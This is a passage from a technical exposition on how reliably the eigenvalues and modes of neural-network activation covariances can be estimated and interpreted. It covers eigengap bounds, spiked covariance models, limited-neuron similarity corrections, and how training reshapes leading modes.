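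The same study shows how gaps between eigenvalues affect modes in real data. Quadrelli and colleagues compared two sets of monthly winter maps of the northern hemisphere, each equivalent to about 150 independent months. The first mode of sea-level pressure was typically mixed with the second by an angle of about 8 degrees. The error was almost twice as large for the first mode of the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level, where the leading eigenvalues are closer together. They estimated that determining this mode as accurately as the sea-level pressure mode would take about 450 months.

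### Relative gaps

The table also shows that the Davis–Kahan bound can be very pessimistic. It is seven times the typical sine for modes 2 and 3 together, and about twelve times for mode 4. The bound applies the full error of 0.4 to every mode, but most of that error comes from uncertainty about the variance of mode 1, and that uncertainty does not rotate mode 4.

Leakage between two modes depends on the ratio of their eigenvalues. Suppose the layer had a fifth unit and a fifth mode with eigenvalue 0.1. The gap between the fourth and fifth modes would be 0.4, so the Davis–Kahan bound for each would be 2, which is useless because a sine can't exceed 1. But the fourth eigenvalue would be five times the fifth, and the typical sine from mixing between them would be only 0.018.

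Moritz Jirak and Martin Wahl proved bounds that use this. They measure each entry of the covariance error relative to its natural size, √(λₖλⱼ), so their bounds depend on relative gaps between eigenvalues instead of absolute ones. Under their conditions, the leakage formula becomes a guarantee up to constants, so their bounds are better for modes far down the list. They do not help with modes 2 and 3, whose eigenvalues differ by only 5% and are close in both absolute and relative terms.

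### Reconstruction is not identification

Some well-known guarantees for kernel PCA don't involve gaps, but these guarantees concern reconstruction error. This is the average squared length of what we discard when we project new activations onto the first k sample modes.

Haddouche, Guedj and Shawe-Taylor (2020), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Kernel PCA*, restate the main results. One is a 2005 theorem by Shawe-Taylor and colleagues for activation vectors no longer than R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the reconstruction error on new inputs is at most

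min over ℓ ≤ k of [Σⱼ>ℓ λ̂ⱼ + ((1 + √ℓ)/√n) · √((2/n) Σᵢ k(xᵢ, xᵢ)²)] + R²√((18/n) log(2n/δ)).

The first term is the variance outside the first ℓ sample modes. The others are allowances for sampling error, and they shrink roughly as 1/√n. Nothing in the formula depends on the difference between one eigenvalue and the next. (The theorem uses uncentred activations, but this doesn't affect the point about gaps.)

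In any k-dimensional subspace, the sample variance differs from the population variance by at most k‖Σ̂ − Σ‖. The first k sample modes capture at least as much sample variance as the first k population modes do. The population variance they capture is therefore within 2k‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ of the maximum, whatever the gaps between eigenvalues.

In the example, the best two-dimensional summary keeps modes 1 and 2, which together have a variance of 14 out of 18.3. If sampling error replaced mode 2 entirely with mode 3, the summary would keep 13.8. Rotating mode 2 toward mode 3 by an angle θ would reduce the variance kept by 0.2 sin²θ. A small gap makes the two modes easy to confuse, but it also means that confusing them loses little variance, so the two effects cancel for reconstruction.

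A reconstruction guarantee is not enough for interpreting individual modes. It can support the claim that two modes keep about three quarters of the variance of new inputs, but it does not establish which two directions they are. If sample mode 2 lies halfway between population modes 2 and 3, its scores have a correlation of about 0.7 with each of those two mode functions. A researcher who sorts the inputs by these scores sees a blend of two distinctions and may label it as one.

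Sriperumbudur and Sterge make the same distinction formally in their own setting, proving that subspace convergence is a stronger property than convergence of the reconstruction error. Even subspace convergence does not determine which axes inside the subspace are the population modes.

A 2007 theorem by Blanchard, Bousquet and Zwald shows that the reconstruction estimate can converge faster than 1/√n, and in favourable cases at about log(n)/n, when the modes left out hold little variance. As Haddouche and colleagues restate it, the theorem assumes that k(x, x) is the same for every input. A Gaussian kernel satisfies this, but a linear kernel does only if all the activation vectors have the same norm. The theorem's universal constant may be as large as 120,000, so the theorem gives a convergence rate rather than a bound worth computing for a real sample.

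### A simulation with known modes

Because Σ is unknown for a real network, Nam and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated activations. They drew 10,000 inputs with 1,000 independent Gaussian coordinates and set the variance of the kth coordinate to k^(−α), for several values of α. The population modes are then the coordinate axes, and the true eigenvalues are known.

The sample eigenvalues were accurate except near the end of the list, around k = 1,000. Individual directions were accurate only for modes whose eigenvalues were large compared with the median eigenvalue. The span of the first k modes was more accurate than the individual modes. Nam and colleagues found that, for every k, the average share of the population modes' squared length outside the sample span was below 0.25. For a random subspace of 100 of the 1,000 dimensions, that share would be about 0.9.

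This ordering agrees with the theory, but the accuracy of a direction probably depends on the relative gap between eigenvalues rather than their size. In a power law, the gap between the kth eigenvalue and its neighbour is roughly α/k times the eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalues also have the widest relative gaps. For α = 1, the leakage formula predicts a typical sine of 0.03 for mode 1 and 0.19 for mode 10. By mode 50 the predicted squared sine is about 0.8, far outside the range where the formula is valid. The simulation could not separate the effects of size and gap because it had no large eigenvalues that were close together.

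Nam and colleagues conclude that the method is accurate enough for their purposes because they are mostly interested in the first few modes. They also usually report how much of the target the first k modes express together, which depends only on the span of those modes. Their conclusion holds for these cumulative measures, but it doesn't extend to interpreting single modes in every trained network.

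In their experiments on image classifiers trained with different learning rates, the more accurate classifiers had more similar eigenvalues among the modes that separate the classes, and a larger drop after the last of these modes. For a ten-class task, this means about nine modes with similar eigenvalues, well above the rest. The drop makes the nine-dimensional subspace easy to estimate, but the individual modes within it are hard to estimate because their eigenvalues are so close. A researcher who labels the third mode of such a network "round digits against straight ones" may therefore be describing a pattern that would not appear in another sample.

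### Eigengaps in learned embeddings

Dhinagar, Chhatbar and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring the Eigengap*, apply this theory to networks trained on small datasets, mainly brain scans. They argue that such networks fail because noise in the covariance closes the gaps between eigenvalues, and that training on images together with text keeps the gaps open. Their criterion for whether mode k is recoverable is

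λₖ ≳ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖,

where ≳ means "at least as large as, up to a constant".

The criterion compares the error with the eigenvalue, but the Davis–Kahan bound that Dhinagar and colleagues quote in support of it has the gap in the denominator. The two generally disagree, except when a mode stands alone above eigenvalues close to zero, because its gap is then about as large as its eigenvalue. Meeting the criterion is not sufficient for a mode to be stable. Modes 2 and 3 in the example meet it easily, with eigenvalues about ten times the error of 0.4, yet they are often mixed up in a sample of 1,000. Meeting it is not necessary either, because the hypothetical fifth mode, with an eigenvalue of 0.1, fails it even though the sine of the angle between its sample and population versions is typically only about 0.02 for Gaussian data. Dhinagar and colleagues write that the theorem implies a mode is stable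 "only when" its eigenvalue exceeds the error, but an upper bound on the angle cannot show that a mode is unstable.

They also estimate the covariance error as √(D/N), where D is the number of dimensions and N the number of samples. This omits the factor λ₁, so multiplying all the activations by ten would increase every eigenvalue a hundredfold without changing the threshold. Using D also overstates the error when a few modes dominate, as Koltchinskii and Lounici showed.

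The experiments measure how much the learned representation depends on the training data, not sampling error. In one, Dhinagar and colleagues gave every MNIST digit a random coloured background, trained networks on between 0.5% and 100% of the 60,000 images, and measured the angle between each network's leading subspace and that of a network trained on plenty of data. The angles were much larger for the image-only networks than for the networks trained with text. But each training set produced a different network, with a different Φ and therefore a different Σ. They always computed the modes from test images, so shrinking the training set did not reduce the number of inputs used to compute Σ̂. The Davis–Kahan theorem therefore does not predict these angles.

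Stability is also less closely linked to performance than Dhinagar and colleagues suggest. They count the modes along which the squared difference between classes is at least a tenth of the mode's variance. With 0.5% of the training images, this count was 9.0 in every run for the networks trained with text, while for the image-only networks it averaged 8.3, with a standard deviation of 2.1. Yet the image-only networks classified better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991 against 0.956 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

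In the brain scans, the number of modes needed to explain 95% of the variance rose from 3 to 122 in one type of network trained with text when the training data was cut from 100% to 5%. Dhinagar and colleagues attribute the rise to sampling noise in the covariance. But the network's area under the curve also fell, from 0.917 to 0.521, so it had learned almost nothing about the diagnosis from the smallest training set. A change in the representation itself could equally explain the extra modes. Separating the two explanations would require computing the covariance of the same trained network while varying only the number of inputs.

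## What happens when there are nearly as many units as inputs?

The four-unit layer in the last example had 250 inputs for every unit. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, and a researcher may have only a few times as many inputs. When the ratio of units to inputs, γ = p/n, is not small, a flat population spectrum produces a sloping sample spectrum, and a sample mode can have an eigenvalue well above the others while pointing far away from the population mode.

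### How noise produces a slope

Suppose a layer has p = 512 units whose activations are independent of one another, each with variance 1. Every population eigenvalue is then 1, and no direction differs from any other. With n = 2,048 inputs, γ is 0.25. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out in 1967 where the sample eigenvalues fall when p and n are both large. They fill a band from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

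√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx).

This band, called the bulk, runs here from 0.25 to 2.25, so the largest sample eigenvalue is about nine times the smallest. On a plot, the ranked eigenvalues slope downwards from first to last, so the layer appears to have some strong modes and many weak ones.

For any direction chosen in advance, the sample variance has a standard error of only √(2/n), or about 3%. But the first sample mode is the direction in the 512-dimensional space with the most variance in this particular sample, and some directions have high sample variance by chance. On new inputs, the variance along the first sample mode would be about 1 instead of 2.25.

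The spread also lowers the effective dimension measured from the sample. The true value in this example is 512, but the sample value is about p × exp(−γ/2) when n is at least p. That gives 452 with 2,048 inputs and 311 with 512 inputs, so the same layer appears to have fewer dimensions in a smaller sample.

### A real mode among the noise

The simplest case with some structure has one population mode with eigenvalue ℓ, while all the other eigenvalues are 1. Iain Johnstone introduced models of this kind, which statisticians call spiked models. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2004), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, showed that the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if

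ℓ − 1 > √γ.

Below this threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk, as it would without the mode. (In their notation γ² is n/p, so their critical value of 1 + 1/γ is the same threshold.) Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many inputs as variables, and they conjectured that real data would have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, then dropped the Gaussian assumption and proved what values the sample eigenvalues converge to.

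Above the threshold, as p and n grow with γ fixed, the sample eigenvalue and the squared overlap approach

λ̂ → ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)),

overlap² → (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

The squared overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the sample mode and the population mode, so it is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model* (Paul, 2007) analyses the real Gaussian case. *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models* (Johnstone and Yang, 2018) collects proofs that also cover non-Gaussian data.

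The table shows the formulas' results for the 512-unit layer at three values of ℓ, taken one at a time. Each cell gives the sample eigenvalue, then the squared overlap.

| Inputs | Bulk ends at | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 1.8 | ℓ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.00 | 4.50, 0.50 | not visible | not visible |
| 2,048 | 2.25 | 3.375, 0.83 | 2.36, 0.46 | not visible |
| 8,192 | 1.56 | 3.09, 0.95 | 1.94, 0.84 | 1.62, 0.53 |

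With 2,048 inputs, the sample mode is about 24 degrees from the population mode for ℓ = 3 and 47 degrees for ℓ = 1.8. The mode with ℓ = 1.4 appears in the sample only when √γ is below 0.4, which requires more than 3,200 inputs. The squared overlap between its sample and population modes is zero at 3,200 inputs, 0.5 at 7,680 and 0.9 at about 43,500. The absence of a weak mode from a sample is therefore poor evidence that the population lacks it.

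Baik and colleagues wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value. The proof that Johnstone and Yang set out makes it easier to understand. They split the sample covariance into the part that contains the real mode, the part that contains only noise, and the chance correlations between the two. Eliminating the noise part from the eigenvector equation leaves, for large samples,

λ̂ = ℓ(1 + N(λ̂)), where N(λ) = γ × the average of x/(λ − x) over the noise eigenvalues x.

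N is the extra variance that the sample mode gains by tilting towards noise directions that happen to correlate with its scores. N shrinks as λ moves away from the bulk, so the equation has a solution above the edge b only if its right side exceeds its left side at λ = b. There, N = √γ and b = (1 + √γ)², so the condition is ℓ(1 + √γ) > (1 + √γ)², or ℓ > 1 + √γ.

### A clear gap and a wrong direction

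The sample mode with ℓ = 3 is 24 degrees from the true mode, even though it appears very well separated. Its eigenvalue of 3.375 lies 1.1 above the bulk, about ten times its standard error of 0.11 by North's rule. By the leakage formula, the expected leakage into any one noise direction is only 3/(2,048 × 2²) = 0.0004, or an angle of about one degree. But there are 511 noise directions, so the total leakage is 0.19, close to the 0.17 that the exact formula gives. A check that compares a mode only with its nearest neighbour misses the combined effect of leakage into hundreds of directions.

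The mode with ℓ = 1.8 also passes. For Gaussian noise, the largest noise eigenvalue is typically about 2.23, with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a sample eigenvalue of 2.36 is good evidence that the mode is real. It is much weaker evidence about the mode's direction, because more than half of the sample mode's squared length lies in noise directions. The Davis–Kahan bound is valid but uninformative here. Noise alone makes the covariance error 1.25, so even for ℓ = 3 the bound on the sine of the angle between the sample and true modes is above 1.

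Grouping modes into a block does not solve this problem, because the modes leak into directions outside the block. Johnstone and Yang separate the two errors for a layer with several distinct real modes. Each sample mode converges on the right direction within the space spanned by the real modes as n grows, at a rate that depends on the gaps between the real modes. The leakage into noise remains as long as γ stays the same. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* gives the same limit for a single mode and concludes that the sample direction is consistent only if γ tends to zero.

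The scores are less affected than the direction, because each noise direction carries less variance than the real mode. On new inputs, the scores from the sample mode have a correlation of about 0.97 with the true mode function for ℓ = 3, and about 0.78 for ℓ = 1.8. The sample eigenvalue overstates the variance along the sample mode on new inputs. When the population eigenvalue is ℓ = 1.8, this variance is 2.36 in the sample but 1.37 on new inputs.

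### Where real activations depart from the model

The formulas assume that the noise has the same variance in every direction. Johnstone and Yang point to a generalised spiked model that drops this assumption, and *The Asymptotic Properties of the Extreme Eigenvectors of High-dimensional Generalized Spiked Covariance* (2024) studies the eigenvectors in such a model. The threshold for ℓ then depends on all the noise variances t:

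γ × the average of t²/(ℓ − t)² = 1.

If every t is 1, this gives the earlier threshold. Suppose instead that half the noise directions have variance 0.5 and half have 1.5. The average is still 1, but with γ = 0.25 the bulk ends at about 2.83 instead of 2.25, and the threshold rises from 1.5 to about 2.03. A researcher who assumed equal noise would count every eigenvalue between 2.25 and 2.83 as a separate mode.

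If the noise units are independent and their fourth moments are finite, non-Gaussian activations leave the limits unchanged and can only change the size of the random variation around them. Extreme inputs are a more serious problem. Suppose the 512-unit layer contains only noise, but one of the 2,048 inputs has an activation vector five times the usual length. That input alone produces a sample eigenvalue of about 7.3. The formulas would then imply a population mode with ℓ = 7 and a squared overlap of 0.95, even though the sample mode mostly reflects that one input. A first mode like the one in Llama-3.1-8B, which came mainly from the first position of each text, therefore needs a different kind of check, however far above the bulk it lies.

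n is also misleading when the inputs depend on one another. Delisle and Tan's 65,705 activations from Pythia-160M, whose layers have 768 units, give γ = 0.012. But the activations came from 88 articles, and positions in the same article resemble each other, so the effective number of inputs is smaller. How much smaller depends on how similar the positions are.

Many trained layers have eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law, so the spectrum has no flat part and no cutoff that separates signal from noise. The leading modes are still the safest to trust because their eigenvalues are furthest above the rest. In the one-mode model with large ℓ, the squared sine of the angle between the sample and population modes is about γ/ℓ. At ℓ = 100, their squared overlap is 0.997 for 2,048 inputs and still 0.96 for only 128 inputs, a quarter of the number of units. *Asymptotics of empirical eigenstructure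 for high dimensional spiked covariance* (Wang and Fan, 2017) gives a general treatment that accounts for the size of the mode, the number of inputs and the number of dimensions. *Limiting Laws for Divergent Spiked Eigenvalues and Largest Non-spiked Eigenvalue* (2017) finds that for very large eigenvalues the sample mode is a good estimate of the population mode, apart from its sign. When several such eigenvalues are equal, the sample modes lie close to the space spanned by the population modes.

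The image classifiers that Nam and colleagues studied had a layer of 512 units and 50,000 training images, so γ is about 0.01. Noise of equal variance in every direction would then produce eigenvalues from about 0.81 to 1.21 times its true variance, which cannot account for the large leading modes they found. With 1,000 images, the same layer would have γ = 0.51, and the noise eigenvalues would range from 0.08 to 2.94 times the true variance.

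### When the units are also a sample

In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit in a layer, so only the inputs are a sample. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain area. Theorists sometimes treat a finite layer as a sample of units from an infinitely wide one. In both cases, the missing units distort the modes even if the inputs are fixed.

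Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) studied this case using the Gram matrix in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*. They held the inputs fixed and modelled a recording of N neurons as N random weighted sums of the full set of neurons. The relevant ratio is then the number of inputs divided by N. With few neurons, the sample modes spread over many of the modes of the full set, an effect called delocalisation. They tested their predictions on the image network ResNet18's activations for CIFAR-10 pictures. The measured overlaps matched the theory, and the number of leading modes with an overlap near 1 fell as N decreased.

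This distortion affects scores that compare two representations. One of these is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which for centred Gram matrices K and L is

CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(K²) tr(L²)).

CKA equals 1 if the two matrices are the same up to scale. Recording a limited number of neurons leaves the numerator right on average but inflates tr(K²), for the same reason that noise spreads the bulk. If the full representation has 20 equal modes, then under the random-sum model the CKA between a recording and the full representation it came from would be only about 0.70 with 20 neurons, and 0.95 with 200.

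The error can also change which of two models appears more like the brain. Kang and colleagues constructed an artificial "brain" whose eigenvalues follow a power law with exponent −1.2. One model shared mainly the brain's first three modes, and another shared mainly the next three. They compared each model with the brain using a form of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) that averages the overlaps among the ten leading modes of each representation. The second model scored higher when they used the full set of neurons, but the first scored higher with 200 inputs and 30 neurons, because the weaker modes had delocalised more.

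Their correction fits a power law to the sample eigenvalues, calculates how much delocalisation that power law implies, and then searches for the overlaps in the full set that best explain the measured ones. In simulations where the two representations were identical, the corrected similarity was close to the true value of 1 even with about 20 neurons. The correction can recover only the leading modes, and recording more neurons increases the number of modes it can recover much more than showing more inputs does.

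Kang and colleagues also applied the correction to recordings from V2, an area of the primate visual cortex. They compared 20 of the 103 recorded neurons with 32 image models. The corrected similarity was consistently higher than the raw score, and some models with low raw scores moved up relative to others. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the correction is meant to raise the scores. The result also relies on a power law for the full set of neurons. A stronger test would check whether the corrected scores from 20 neurons predict the scores from all 103.

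This kind of sampling can make eigenvalues come out too large or too small. In their simulations, Kang and colleagues report overestimates for power laws that fall more slowly than k⁻² and underestimates for steeper ones. Neither error can hold across the whole spectrum, because the random sums preserve the total variance on average, so overestimates of some eigenvalues must be offset by underestimates of others.

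### Estimating the spectrum from few inputs and few units

Chun, Chung and Lee (2025), in *Estimating the Spectral Moments of the Kernel Integral Operator*, treat both inputs and units as samples. Instead of correcting the eigenvalues one at a time, they estimate the spectral moments

m(r) = Σₖ λₖʳ,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues for infinitely many inputs and units. Together, all the moments determine the spectrum.

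The obvious estimate of m(2) takes the n by p matrix of activations and averages the product

Φ(i, α) Φ(j, α) Φ(j, β) Φ(i, β)

over all pairs of inputs i, j and all pairs of units α, β. If i and j are the same input, or α and β are the same unit, the product contains squares, which are positive even for pure noise. These terms produce an error of order 1/n + 1/p. In the noise example, with total variance scaled to 1, the estimate would be 1/2,048 + 1/512 = 0.0024, the same as for about 410 equal modes. The correct value for an infinitely wide layer of independent units is zero.

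Chun and colleagues remove the error by averaging only over products in which the inputs are all different and so are the units. For higher moments there are too many such products to list, so they restrict the average to inputs and units in increasing order and build the sum step by step. The estimate is still unbiased, and the computation grows in proportion to rn²p.

The 1/p term is an error only when the goal is to estimate the modes of a hypothetical wider layer. For a layer with 512 units, the true second moment in the noise example is 1/512, and only the 1/2,048 comes from sampling. A researcher who wants the modes of one particular network should therefore correct only for the finite number of inputs.

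In a test on a Gaussian kernel with a known spectrum, using 300 inputs and 600 random units, the method's estimates of the second to seventh moments agreed closely with the true values. Methods that corrected only for the inputs or only for the units remained biased. In another test, the true spectrum had 20 equal eigenvalues of 0.3, and the spectrum recovered from the estimated moments, using 100 inputs and 100 units, was nearly flat. Recovering eigenvalues from moments is generally less reliable than estimating the moments, and in a test with exponentially decaying eigenvalues the result was sensitive to the algorithm's settings.

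Chun and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer of 32 to 1,024 units on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. They used 29 random initialisations and computed the moments from 1,000 test images throughout training. The ordinary estimates differed greatly between widths, but the unbiased ones nearly coincided. In the networks with 1,024 units, a random 128 units gave almost the same estimates as the full layer. Some of the apparent differences between narrow and wide networks were therefore due to estimation bias that depends on the number of units.

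The centred modes could still have differed between widths despite this agreement. Chun and colleagues do not subtract the mean, and activations in these networks are never negative, so the mean is probably a large part of the signal. Higher moments also depend almost entirely on the largest eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is 0.5 and the next is 0.1, their fourth powers are 0.0625 and 0.0001. Close agreement in the fourth moment could therefore come mostly from the mean, even if the weaker modes differed.

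Using a subset of units also depends on the units being interchangeable. Chun and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates so that the units of a very wide trained layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. If a single unit had most of the variance, a random sample of 128 of the 1,024 units would miss it seven times out of eight, and the estimated spectrum would then lack the largest mode.

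## Why does training change the leading modes?

Gradient descent changes a layer in response to the error in the output, and that error depends on the labels. In simple models, this adds a mode along the labels, or along a smoothed version of them. The exact results are all for models much simpler than a deep network, and the evidence for deep networks comes from experiments.

### One gradient step on the activations

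Suppose the activations on the training inputs could move independently of one another, with no weights behind them. Let H be the n by p matrix with one row of activations for each input, a the vector of readout weights, and y the vector of n labels. For the squared loss ½‖Ha − y‖², the gradient with respect to H is (Ha − y)aᵀ. If the output starts at zero, so that H₀a = 0, one step of size η gives

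H₁ = H₀ + ηyaᵀ.

Every input's activations move along the same direction a, by an amount proportional to the input's label. The Gram matrix becomes

H₁H₁ᵀ = H₀H₀ᵀ + η(H₀ayᵀ + y(H₀a)ᵀ) + η²‖a‖²yyᵀ.

The middle term is zero because H₀a = 0, so the step adds exactly η²‖a‖²yyᵀ. This matrix has one non-zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector y. Centring the Gram matrix only replaces y with its deviations from the mean label.

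If y is orthogonal to the scores of all the existing modes, the addition is a new mode with the labels as its scores. If y matches the scores of an existing mode, that mode grows. Otherwise the labels mix with the existing modes, and the labels dominate the first mode only when η²‖a‖²‖y‖² is large compared with the existing eigenvalues.

Suppose a layer has three units. On four inputs, the first two units have activations (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the third starts at 0. The labels are 1, −1, −1 and 1, in the same order. The readout ignores the first two units and multiplies the third by c. One step with η = 1/c² sets the third unit to the label divided by c, which fits the labels exactly for any nonzero c. This adds a mode with eigenvalue 1/c² to the existing modes, whose eigenvalues are 9 and 1. The new eigenvalue is 0.25 (2% of the variance) when c = 2, but 16 (62%) when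 c = 0.25, which makes the label mode the leading one.

With smaller steps, the total change still converges to yaᵀ/‖a‖² if the readout a stays fixed, because the remaining error stays proportional to y. A small readout therefore requires a large change in the representation, while a large one lets the network fit the labels with a change too small to affect the leading modes, which theorists call lazy training. With C outputs instead of one, the change is a matrix of rank at most C, by the same argument.

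### When the weights move

A real layer can't move each input's activations separately, because all inputs share the same weights. Suppose the layer is linear, H = ZW, where each row of Z is what the layer receives for one input. A gradient step on the weights W gives

H₁ = H₀ + ηZZᵀyaᵀ,

so ZZᵀy takes the place of y in the new Gram matrix. Multiplying by ZZᵀ scales each component of the labels by an eigenvalue of the incoming Gram matrix. If the labels have equal components along two incoming modes with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the added scores contain them in the ratio 9 to 1, and 99% of their squared length lies along the first. Label patterns that follow large modes of the layer below therefore have an advantage.

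Because all inputs share the same weights, the step also moves the activations of an unseen input z by η(z·Zᵀy)a. A step on free activations would leave them unchanged.

Most layers apply a nonlinear function after the weights, so the step affects each unit differently and the addition no longer has exactly rank one. *Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives the general rule for small steps as the free-activation gradient multiplied by a matrix Θ, which describes how much a weight change from one input moves the activations for another. For the linear layer, Θ is ZZᵀ for every unit. In a deep network, Θ depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the current weights, so no simple formula gives the new modes.

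### Label modes in a small trained network

Fan and Wang (2020) reported an early observation of such modes in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved what distribution the Gram matrix's eigenvalues follow when the weights are random, by applying a Marchenko–Pastur calculation once per layer. They used this prediction as the baseline for a trained network with three hidden layers of 800 units. The training set had 1,000 random points on a sphere in 800 dimensions, and each label was a nonlinear function of the point's position along one fixed direction.

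After training, the spectrum had large outliers well separated from the bulk, and the bulk covered a wider range. The first two eigenvectors of the last layer's uncentred Gram matrix accounted for 96% of the variance of the training labels. Two random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space would account for about 0.2%.

This result agrees with the one-step argument, but it comes from one small simulation whose target depends on only one direction. The 96% applies only to the training labels, which the network fitted almost perfectly. On new inputs, its predictions explained 81% of the variance, so part of the alignment may come from memorised details of the training set. Fan and Wang saw qualitatively similar outliers after training a network to separate two classes of CIFAR-10 images, but their theorems don't cover trained weights.

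### One large step

Theorists, beginning with Ba and colleagues (2022), have since analysed a single gradient step large enough to change the representation. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (Lobo, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) works out how such a step changes the eigenvalues and mode functions.

The network has one hidden layer, and only its first-layer weights are trained. The inputs x are Gaussian vectors in d dimensions with no preferred direction, and the label is g(w*·x) plus noise, where w* is a fixed unit vector. The function g is bounded and smooth enough, averages to zero, and has a non-zero average slope. The numbers of hidden units and training examples grow in proportion to d, while the step size grows at least as fast as √d but more slowly than d.

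Under these conditions, the step adds nearly the same vector to every unit's weights, multiplied by that unit's readout weight. This vector is proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which points along w* on average. Lobo and colleagues prove that, averaged over training sets, a wide layer then has almost the same kernel as a random layer that receives stretched inputs:

k₁(x, x') = k₀(Γ^½x, Γ^½x'), where Γ = A·I + B·w*w*ᵀ.

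Here k₀ is the kernel before the step and I is the identity matrix. A stays close to 1, and B grows in proportion to η²/d. They call this a spiked kernel because one eigenvalue of Γ, in the direction w*, differs from the rest.

For ReLU units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, the linear function w*·x is a mode function, and its eigenvalue rises by B/(4d). The spike adds nothing to the eigenvalues of linear functions in perpendicular directions. Before the step, all the linear functions have the same eigenvalue of about 1/(4d), so the step multiplies the eigenvalue for w* by about 1 + B. With d = 300 and B = 30, that eigenvalue rises from 0.0008 to 0.026, while the other 299 barely change. The step therefore opens a large spectral gap between the mode along w* and the other linear modes, where there was none before.

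The largest mode changes in a different way. The kernel is uncentred, and this mode, with an eigenvalue of about 0.16, is nearly constant across inputs. Its function before the step is proportional to the input's length ‖x‖, which hardly varies in high dimensions. After the step it is close to the length of the stretched input,

√(A‖x‖² + B(w*·x)²).

The function now depends on the square of w*·x, which belonged to a separate and much weaker mode before training. Training has therefore mixed two old mode functions as well as rescaling eigenvalues. In the example, the squared part has a coefficient of about 0.07, so it accounts for only 0.5% of the function's squared length. The theory guarantees that this coefficient is small whenever B is small compared with d. Centring would remove most of this mode and leave the linear function along w* as the leading mode.

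The average over training sets leaves out one source of error. In any single network, the stretch lies along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which differs from w* because the training set is finite. Even with noiseless labels, the squared overlap between the two is at most about 0.5 when there are as many training examples as input dimensions, and at most about 0.91 when there are ten times as many. Computing Σ̂ from more inputs would not bring the learned direction closer to w*.

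Lobo and colleagues checked the mixing numerically on k₁. Its first eigenvector lined up more closely with the squared term as B grew, while the first eigenvector of k₀ did not. This tests the approximation for the spiked kernel but not for the activations of a trained network. They also trained a ReLU network with 400 units, whose test error approached that of a regression using k₁. The theorem does not cover that experiment because the target, 2t² + 3t + 4 sin(2t) with t = w*·x, is neither bounded nor zero on average.

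### What regularisation removes

A large training step leaves the old modes in place. Lobo and colleagues prove that each eigenvalue after the step is at least a fixed fraction of its old value. But long training with a penalty on large activations can eliminate modes.

Li and Huang return to free activations and add two penalties to the squared loss: λ/2 times the squared size of the readout, and μ/2 times the squared size of the activations. Let Y be the n by C matrix of labels, and let σᵢ be the eigenvalues of YYᵀ, which measure how strong each label pattern is. If the readout is always the best one for the current activations, a Gram matrix with eigenvalue k along the i-th pattern costs

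½[λσᵢ/(k + λ) + μk].

The first term falls as k grows, because a larger mode lets smaller readout weights fit the labels. The second is the penalty on the activations. Minimising the sum gives

kᵢ = λ(√(σᵢ/(λμ)) − 1) if σᵢ > λμ, and kᵢ = 0 otherwise.

With λ = 1 and μ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1. Label patterns of strength 10, 1 and 0.05 end with eigenvalues of 9, 2.2 and 0. Li and Huang note that eigenvalues far above the threshold grow only as √σᵢ, which they describe as making the spectrum more even. Near the threshold, the spectrum becomes less even, and strengths of 0.2 and 0.11 give eigenvalues of 0.41 and 0.05.

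At most C of the σᵢ are non-zero, so at most C modes survive. The proof also covers other convex losses. At a stationary point, the penalty's gradient with respect to the activations must cancel the loss gradient passed back through the readout, which lies in the span of the C readout vectors. The penalty would shrink any component of the activations outside that span, so none can remain. Li and Huang connect this to neural collapse, in which the activations of each class merge late in a classifier's training.

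The formula also implies that single modes can't always be interpreted. If a classifier has C equally common classes and its labels mark the correct class with a 1 and the rest with 0, all C label patterns have the same strength. The surviving eigenvalues are then equal, which determines the subspace that their modes span but not the individual modes. The optimiser can have the same effect. Muon keeps the directions of a gradient matrix but sets its non-zero singular values to one, and Li and Huang find that under Muon all surviving eigenvalues become equal even when the label patterns differ in strength.

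In practice, weight decay penalises the weights rather than the activations. Li and Huang acknowledge that this affects different activations by different amounts, so the uniform penalty in their formula no longer holds. They do prove that, in a linear network with one hidden layer, weight decay on both layers is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of the overall map, which also favours low rank. Neither result proves that a deep nonlinear network keeps only C modes.

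In one experiment, the formula matched the eigenvalues of a kernel trained by gradient descent, including where it predicts zero. A second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. As μ increased, the effective rank of the representation fell sharply to about 10, the number of classes. But at small μ it was much higher, although the theorem limits the rank to C for every positive μ. Unfinished training could explain this, because activations outside the label patterns decay only at a rate proportional to μ. With μ = 0.001, their part of the Gram matrix takes about 1,150 units of training time to shrink by a factor of ten. A real network whose training stops early may also keep modes that the penalty would eventually remove.

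### Directions that predict the label

A different account starts from very small weights. Consider one unit with incoming weights w, readout weight a and a smooth activation function s. While the network's output is still close to zero, a gradient step changes w by (ηa/n) Σᵢ yᵢs'(w·zᵢ)zᵢ, where zᵢ is what the layer receives for input i. For small w, the slope s'(w·z) is approximately s'(0) + s''(0)w·z, so

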